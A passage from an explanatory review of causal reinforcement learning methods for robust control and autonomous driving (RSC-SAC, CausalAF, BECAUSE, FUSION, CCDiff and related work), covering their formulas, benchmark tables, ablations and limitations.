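2. In a share β of each training batch, the algorithm picks one state variable at random and replaces its value with the value from another sample.
3. A causal model predicts the reward and next state that follow from the altered state.
4. SAC trains the policy on the mixture of real and altered data.

To replace variable i of a state s, the algorithm searches the batch for the sample k with the highest score:

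score(k) = (sᵢ − sᵢᵏ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sⱼ − sⱼᵏ)²

A high score means that the sample differs a lot in the chosen variable and little in the others. For example, if the algorithm is replacing the brightness of a bright, busy road with (brightness, traffic) = (0.9, 0.8), the sample (0.1, 0.75) scores 0.8²/0.05² = 256, and (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.7²/0.7² = 1. The algorithm therefore uses 0.1 as the new brightness, which gives (0.1, 0.8), a dark road with heavy traffic.

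The winning sample is a dark, busy road, so this case requires an exception in the training data, but the rule can also work without one. If the batch contains only (0.2, 0.1) and (0.85, 0.7), the scores are 1 and 0.25, and the altered state is (0.2, 0.8), which is again dark and busy.

The same rule can produce impossible states. For example, if the two variables are traffic and the gap to the car ahead, the state (0.8, 0.1) is a busy road with a car close in front. An empty road, (0, 1), scores 0.64/0.81 = 0.79 as a source for a new traffic value, while a similar busy road, (0.75, 0.2), scores 0.25. The rule therefore favors the empty road, and the swap produces (0, 0.1), a road with no cars and a car close in front. Ding and colleagues concede that the swap sometimes breaks true causal links within the state and that performance then drops. The learned graph cannot prevent this because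 its arrows run only from one step to the next, as in GRADER.

The causal model is necessary because the recorded next state no longer fits the altered state. If the alteration makes the road dark, for example, the road should still be dark a moment later. The model encodes each state and action variable separately, and a matrix G of zeros and ones determines which of them can influence each output. The Brightness task has 26 inputs (24 state variables and two action variables) and 25 outputs (the next state variables and the reward), so G has 26 × 25 = 650 possible arrows from inputs to outputs. Training minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖G‖ₚ on the arrows. Gradient descent learns the graph and the rest of the model together, whereas GRADER finds its arrows with independence tests.

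Theorem 2 compares exact worst-case policies, so it does not cover RSC-SAC, which never searches for the worst distribution of the confounder. SAC instead maximizes average performance on the mixture, and the swaps stand in for what a different hidden cause might have produced.

### Eight tasks with broken correlations

Ding and colleagues found no existing benchmark for spurious correlations within the state, so they built eight tasks in two simulators, four for driving and four for a robot arm. In each task, a regularity that holds during training is reversed at test time. In the table, 1.00 is SAC's reward without a shift. "Best other" is the best of six further methods, which include ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary that disturbs the observations, and two versions of ordinary robust training with noisy states.

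| Task | Regularity in training | SAC, shifted | Best other, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Busy by day, empty by night | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Cube's colour matches its side of the table | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | Shape of the dirt matches the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
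| Behavior | The other driver speeds up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on green | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Door | Handle low when the door is near | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC does best under every shift and loses little performance when nothing changes, though it learns more slowly than SAC. It recovers least on Door but still far outperforms the other methods there. Ordinary robust training often does worse than no robust training. On Crossing, robust training with Gaussian noise scores 0.47, compared with 0.81 for plain SAC. This fits the argument about the ball, since small random disturbances do not resemble a pedestrian crossing on red.

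The benchmark also suits the method well. In six of the tasks, the test reverses a pairing of two scene features, and swapping one variable at a time produces such reversed pairs. In Behavior and Crossing, the test instead changes how another road user acts. This changes how the world responds to the car, and it counts as a shift in a hidden cause only if that cause is the other person's temperament. RSC-SAC's largest gain is on Behavior, so the method also helps when the test does more than reverse a pairing.

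### Which parts matter

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the method in three tasks and measured the reward under shift. The first row repeats the results for plain SAC for comparison.

| Version | Lift | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| No causal graph in the model | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| No model (recorded reward and next state kept) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
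| No confounder distribution | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Full method | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

A model without the graph does about as well as no model. Ding and colleagues think it keeps many of the spurious correlations, and a picture of generated data from Lift supports this. The generated paths mix the cube's colours with or without the graph, but they keep the spatial pattern of the real paths only with it. This is good evidence that the graph helps, though on Behavior about a third of the gain over SAC remains without any model.

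Ding and colleagues tested whether a sparse graph helps merely because it is sparse. They trained SAC with a penalty on the weights in the first layer of its policy and value networks. The penalty helped in tasks with an irrelevant variable, such as the cube's colour, but not when both correlated variables matter and the test recombines them, as in Stack and Door. Sparsity in the policy therefore cannot explain the whole result. A sparse transition model with the wrong arrows would have been a closer comparison.

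RSC-SAC works well when the share of altered data, β, is between 20% and 70%. At 1%, it behaves like SAC and gains no robustness. Above 80%, it performs badly in both the training and test conditions.

RSC-SAC protects less well against ordinary noise. On the Lift task, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, it scores 0.94, close to the 0.96 of a method trained for that noise and well above SAC's 0.77. With ten times as much noise, its score falls to 0.44, about the same as SAC's 0.46.

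All eight tasks use short lists of meaningful variables, with 12 or 24 in the driving tasks. Swapping one pixel between two camera images would not change a meaningful factor, such as whether it is day or night. Ding and colleagues suggest that generative models could first separate an image into such factors, but they did not test this.

### Later tests and other remedies

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes RSC-SAC and an offline version, RSC-IQL, in a library of 17 robust methods. The test is only partly independent, because *RobustRLlib*'s last author, Laixi Shi, was also joint first author of the 2023 paper. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, RSC-IQL scored about the same as the algorithm it builds on (a difference of −0.1, 95% interval −2.7 to 2.1). RSC-SAC belongs to a group of three online methods that gained 5.5 points on average.

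These figures provide little evidence about spurious correlations, because the tests mostly changed physical conditions such as gravity, friction and motor strength. But they show that a method that protects against broken correlations does not necessarily protect against other shifts. More generally, Chen and colleagues found that the type of shift a method targets does not reliably predict where it performs best.

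Their versions also differ from the original. They alter variables that the learned graph marks as non-causal, instead of picking variables at random. That should produce fewer impossible states, but it could leave a correlation intact when both correlated variables matter, as in Stack. The share of altered data in their online version was 25% for walking and reaching tasks, 10% for a maze and 5% for car racing. The last two are below the range Ding and colleagues recommend.

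Other researchers have achieved some of the same robustness in other ways. In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that favours simple, consistent behaviour outperformed SAC on a simulated walker with irrelevant variables added to its state. This agrees with the finding that sparsity alone helps with distractions. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) also object that standard robust methods focus on small, uncorrelated changes. They prove that rewarding an agent for visiting a wide variety of states protects it against some structured changes, without using a causal graph.

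Misleading correlations can come from an agent's own policy as well as from hidden common causes. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies these correlations, which arise because the policy influences both earlier and later observations. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the same route could learn to turn left after passing a red door, and then fail when it starts from somewhere else. Suau shows that a common training technique weakens such habits by scoring each action relative to the average for its state, which gives less weight to the actions the agent already prefers.

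## What can be done when the agent cannot experiment?

GRADER learned that keys open doors by acting until a door opened. A car on a public road cannot experiment with crashes to learn what causes them. Its causal graph has to come either from people who already understand the danger or from recordings of other drivers, and Zhao's group has tried both.

### Drawing the graph by hand

A car can crash harmlessly in a simulator, but random simulated traffic seldom produces dangerous scenes. In *CausalAF*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) generate such scenes from a causal graph that people draw. In their main example, a parked car hides a pedestrian from an approaching automated car, which then has too little time to brake. They argue that an ordinary generative model tends to memorize where the objects stood without learning why the crash happened.

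The graph for this scene has an arrow from the parked car to the automated car, because the parked car blocks the automated car's view. Arrows also run from the automated car and the pedestrian to the collision. Any other vehicles have no arrows.

CausalAF builds a scene one object at a time. A neural network chooses each object's type and then its position, velocity and relation to the objects already there. Two masks make it follow the graph:

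- The order mask allows an object only after all its causes are in the scene. The parked car and the pedestrian can come first, but the automated car has to wait for the parked car.
- The visibility mask hides everything except the new object's direct causes. When the network places the automated car, it receives the parked car as an input, but not the pedestrian or the irrelevant vehicles.

The simulator then runs the scene and scores it 1 if the automated car comes within a small distance of another object, and 0 otherwise. Training makes scenes that score 1 more likely. As in the Crash environment, the automated car brakes for obstacles it detects, so a pedestrian in plain view is not enough to score 1.

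The table shows the share of generated scenes that ended in a collision. Learning to Collide is an earlier method from Zhao's group that describes the relations between objects with a Bayesian network.

| Scene | Learning to Collide | CausalAF without masks | CausalAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (another car runs a red light) | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Crossing (a parked car hides a pedestrian) | 0.69 ± 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.83 ± 0.13 |
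| Highway (a parked car hides oncoming traffic) | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |

CausalAF clearly outperforms Learning to Collide only at the intersection; in the other two scenes, its lead is smaller than the reported variation. The masks make a larger difference. When Ding and colleagues added more irrelevant vehicles, the version without masks got steadily worse, while CausalAF did not.

They also trained four reinforcement learning algorithms on the scenes. One of them, SAC, then had a collision rate of 0.08 on CausalAF's intersection scenes, compared with 0.91 for SAC trained on normal traffic. On Learning to Collide's intersection scenes, which it had not trained on, the rate was 0.03 instead of 0.57. All four algorithms also crashed less in normal traffic. This is good evidence that training on dangerous scenes helps. It doesn't show that causally generated scenes are better for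 training than others, because the comparison includes no agent trained on Learning to Collide's scenes. The driving agents contain no causal graph.

These tests used a two-dimensional simulator with a handful of object types. The method also assumes that the hand-drawn graph is correct, which Ding and colleagues call its main limitation. They prove, under some assumptions, that an unnecessary arrow makes collisions less likely to appear. A missing arrow could be worse. If the person drawing the graph forgot that parked cars block the view, the visibility mask would hide the parked car from the network just when the network has to place the automated car behind it. Because the graph is drawn by hand, it can only include dangers that someone has already thought of.

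### Why a more accurate model can give a worse policy

Recorded data could reveal connections that people overlook. *BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) learns a causal transition model from a fixed dataset and then plans with it. The work starts from objective mismatch, a known difficulty of offline reinforcement learning in which a model that predicts the data better does not always lead to better decisions.

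Suppose that 99% of the recorded steps in the key-and-door task are ordinary moves and 1% are attempts to open the door without the key. A model that predicts every move correctly but wrongly predicts that the door will open without the key is 99% accurate, yet an agent that plans with it always goes straight to the door and fails. Another model that gets 3% of the moves wrong but correctly predicts that the door won't open without the key is about 97% accurate, but it produces far more useful plans.

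Lin and colleagues trace the mismatch to two kinds of hidden cause. One, u_π, comes from whoever produced the data and links the recorded states and actions. The other, u_c, comes from the environment and affects how states and actions lead to the next state. The state-confounded process behind RSC-SAC covers only correlations among the state variables.

A hidden cause of the recorded actions can mislead an agent. Suppose the road ahead is clear half the time, and lorry drivers can see whether it is clear from their high cabs, but the recording does not show this. They overtake in 90% of the clear cases and 10% of the others, and overtaking succeeds only when the road is clear. In the records, 90% of overtaking attempts succeed, but an agent that overtakes without the drivers' view will succeed half the time.

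### A graph inside a matrix

BECAUSE writes the transition model as a product of three parts:

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′) = Σᵢⱼ φᵢ(s, a) Mᵢⱼ μⱼ(s′)

φ turns the current state and action into a list of features, and μ does the same for the next state. The matrix M connects the two lists. If Mᵢⱼ is zero, feature i has no direct effect on feature j, so the nonzero entries are the arrows of a two-layer graph like GRADER's. The difference is that these arrows join learned features instead of variables that someone has defined in advance.

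The algorithm starts with every possible arrow in the graph. It fits φ and μ to the data and, at regular intervals, re-estimates M with independence tests. According to the appendix, each test checks whether feature i is related to feature j with all the other current features held fixed. This should avoid some of the false arrows that GRADER's pairwise tests can produce. However, the learned features may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, which makes the graph harder to check.

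A sparse graph should also reduce the amount of data needed. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. In one regime, the number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of arrows in the graph. The requirement also grows with the square of the planning horizon, and the proof assumes that suitable features are available.

To deal with the hidden causes of the recorded actions, BECAUSE averages its estimates of M with weights:

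M̄ = E[M(u_c) π_β(a | s, u_π)] / E[π_β(a | s, u_π)]

Here π_β is the policy that produced the data, and the averages run over the hidden causes. Lin and colleagues present this as a way to recover the unconfounded transition model, but the formula as printed does not. It weights each case by the probability of the recorded action, which is Bayes' rule, so it returns the relationship already in the data. For the lorry drivers it gives (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, whereas the effect of intervening is the plain average over road conditions, 0.5. The formula is correct if u_c and u_π are independent, but then the weights cancel and there was no confounding to remove. Any benefit in practice probably comes from averaging noisy estimates of the graph.

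The last component is a cautious planner. A separate network E(s, a) learns to give high values to states and actions that are rare in the data, and the planner subtracts this value from the predicted reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − E(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. An action with unfamiliar consequences therefore needs a higher estimated value for the planner to choose it. To train E, the algorithm creates examples of unfamiliar transitions by mixing features from different recorded states.

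### What has to stay the same

The approach depends on the causal graph being the same in training and in use. Lin and colleagues assume that M does not change when the environment's hidden cause does. In the appendix, they make the stronger assumption that the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, do not change either.

A new pairing of colours and positions satisfies both versions of the assumption. A wet road violates the stronger version because it changes how much braking helps, though the arrow from the brake to the car's speed remains. Brake failure removes the arrow, which violates both versions. An agent that can experiment would notice that the brakes no longer work and could revise its graph, but an agent with only old recordings has no such evidence when it starts.

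### Eighteen tasks

Lin and colleagues tested BECAUSE on versions of the group's Lift, Unlock and Crash tasks. For each task, they trained agents on data recorded from random, medium and expert policies, then tested them under the training conditions and under changed ones, giving 18 combinations. The changed conditions altered how the cube's colour related to its position in Lift, the number of doors in Unlock, and the number of pedestrians in Crash.

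Overall, BECAUSE succeeded in 73.3% of in-distribution trials and 43.0% of out-of-distribution trials. MOPO, the strongest of ten other methods, plans with a learned model that has no causal graph. The table averages the published success rates over the three kinds of data.

| Environment | MOPO, in distribution | BECAUSE, in distribution | MOPO, out of distribution | BECAUSE, out of distribution |
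|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 48.8 | 62.0 | 38.2 | 49.1 |
| Unlock | 65.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 59.5 |
| Crash | 46.3 | 81.7 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| All | 53.4 | 73.3 | 28.1 | 43.0 |

On Unlock, the gain from causal structure is largest when the number of doors changes, as expected. On Crash, BECAUSE does very well until the number of pedestrians changes, and then fails in about four trials out of five. Better data didn't help, as its success rate was 19.7% with random data and 20.7% with expert data. A competing method, Denoised MDP, matched it with medium and expert data. GRADER, which could experiment, did far better with a second pedestrian, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

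Removing parts of BECAUSE gave these overall success rates:

| Version | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.3 | 43.0 |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 64.4 | 32.4 |
| No causal discovery (every arrow kept) | 57.9 | 33.2 |
| Graph estimated from all the data at once | 39.3 | 25.2 |

Causal discovery adds about 15 points in distribution and 10 out of distribution, where cautious planning matters just as much. In the last row, estimating the graph without the repeated updates did worse than using no causal discovery at all. None of these versions removes only the reweighting.

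Lin and colleagues also checked whether BECAUSE reduces objective mismatch. In Unlock, they compared the model's prediction error on successful and failed attempts, since a model useful for planning should be more accurate on the successes. With expert data, the gap between the two errors was over four times as large for BECAUSE as for MOPO. With random data, the gap almost vanished, since a causal model cannot recover connections that the recordings barely show.

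Trained on expert data with images instead of lists of variables, BECAUSE solved 63.7% of Unlock trials in distribution and 73.6% out of distribution. The better of two competing methods solved 34.0% and 17.1%. Trained on random data, BECAUSE solved only 15.7% and 5.9%. The images show a small grid, far simpler than a street, and Lin and colleagues still list high-dimensional observations as future work, along with causal graphs that change over time.

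### Driving records and simulated traffic

*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the group's offline causal learning to driving. Its method, FUSION, learned from 2,000 simulated trips by rule-based drivers of varying aggressiveness. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, predicts the next states, rewards, safety costs and actions. Another training objective gives similar representations to situations with similar rewards, costs and consequences. FUSION reached its destination in 90% of trials, compared with 81% for the drivers it learned from, and in 82% when traffic was 1.5 times as dense as in training. The best other method succeeded in 59% of trials in the dense traffic. Without the predictive causal model, FUSION's success there fell to 24%, and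 without the similarity objective it fell to 8%. The evidence for the causal interpretation is weaker than the evidence for performance, because Lin and colleagues read the causal graph from the transformer's attention weights. These weights show what the network uses to make a prediction, which could just as well reflect a spurious correlation. FUSION was also tested only in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator.

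CCDiff, posted in December 2024, also generates dangerous traffic, but it estimates the causal graph instead of asking people for it. In *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw an arrow from one road user to another if the second one's next action depends on the first one's recent movements. They estimate the arrows from attention weights and the time left before a collision. The method then steers only the most connected road users towards a crash and lets the rest drive normally. On real scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with five controlled road users, it scored 0.56 for producing collisions and 0.88 for realism, compared with 0.41 and 0.84 for its closest competitor, CTG. STRIVE produced more collisions (0.81) but scored only 0.22 for realism. The choice of whom to steer mattered most. Collisions occurred in 46% of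 scenes when road users were chosen by the causal ranking, 37% when they were chosen by distance and 31% when people chose them. Requiring the graph to be sparse contributed much less. Without that requirement, 42% of scenes contained a collision, and the vehicles ended up closer to their recorded paths. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the causal part needs tuning and is hard to evaluate directly.

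### Towards foundation models

Lin's causal research at the CMU Safe AI Lab concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Lin's website describes a wider interest in reinforcement learning for these models' reasoning, with applications to driving and robots. Two 2025 papers by Lin, Zhao and others apply this work to driving, though neither method estimates a causal graph.

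*CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses models that handle both text and images to turn official US crash reports into simulated scenes. The models read an investigator's sketch and description, reconstruct the road, and choose from 42 predefined elements such as lane changes and turns. A search procedure then finds speeds and positions that reproduce the crash. The human knowledge comes from these accounts of real accidents, so nobody has to draw a graph for each danger as in CausalAF. The paper comes closest to causal reasoning in its examples of identifying who was at fault, where Li and colleagues check the answer by generating counterfactual versions of the scene.

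The other paper, *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adapts existing driving models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Lin and colleagues bend, shorten and disturb the planned paths, and render what the cameras would have seen along each one. They use the results to train one network that corrects the driving model's path and another that predicts how well each correction will turn out. In scenes from the training set, one driving model, VAD, completed 94.9% of the route after adaptation, up from 50.1%, and its overall driving score rose from 31.9 to 67.0. Lin and colleagues also report improvements in unfamiliar and safety-critical scenes.

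The simulator partly gets around the ban on experiments, because it shows what would have followed from actions no driver took. But in the ordinary test scenes, the other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does. Those tests can show whether the car copes with a new view of the road, but not whether it accounts for how its driving changes the behaviour of others.
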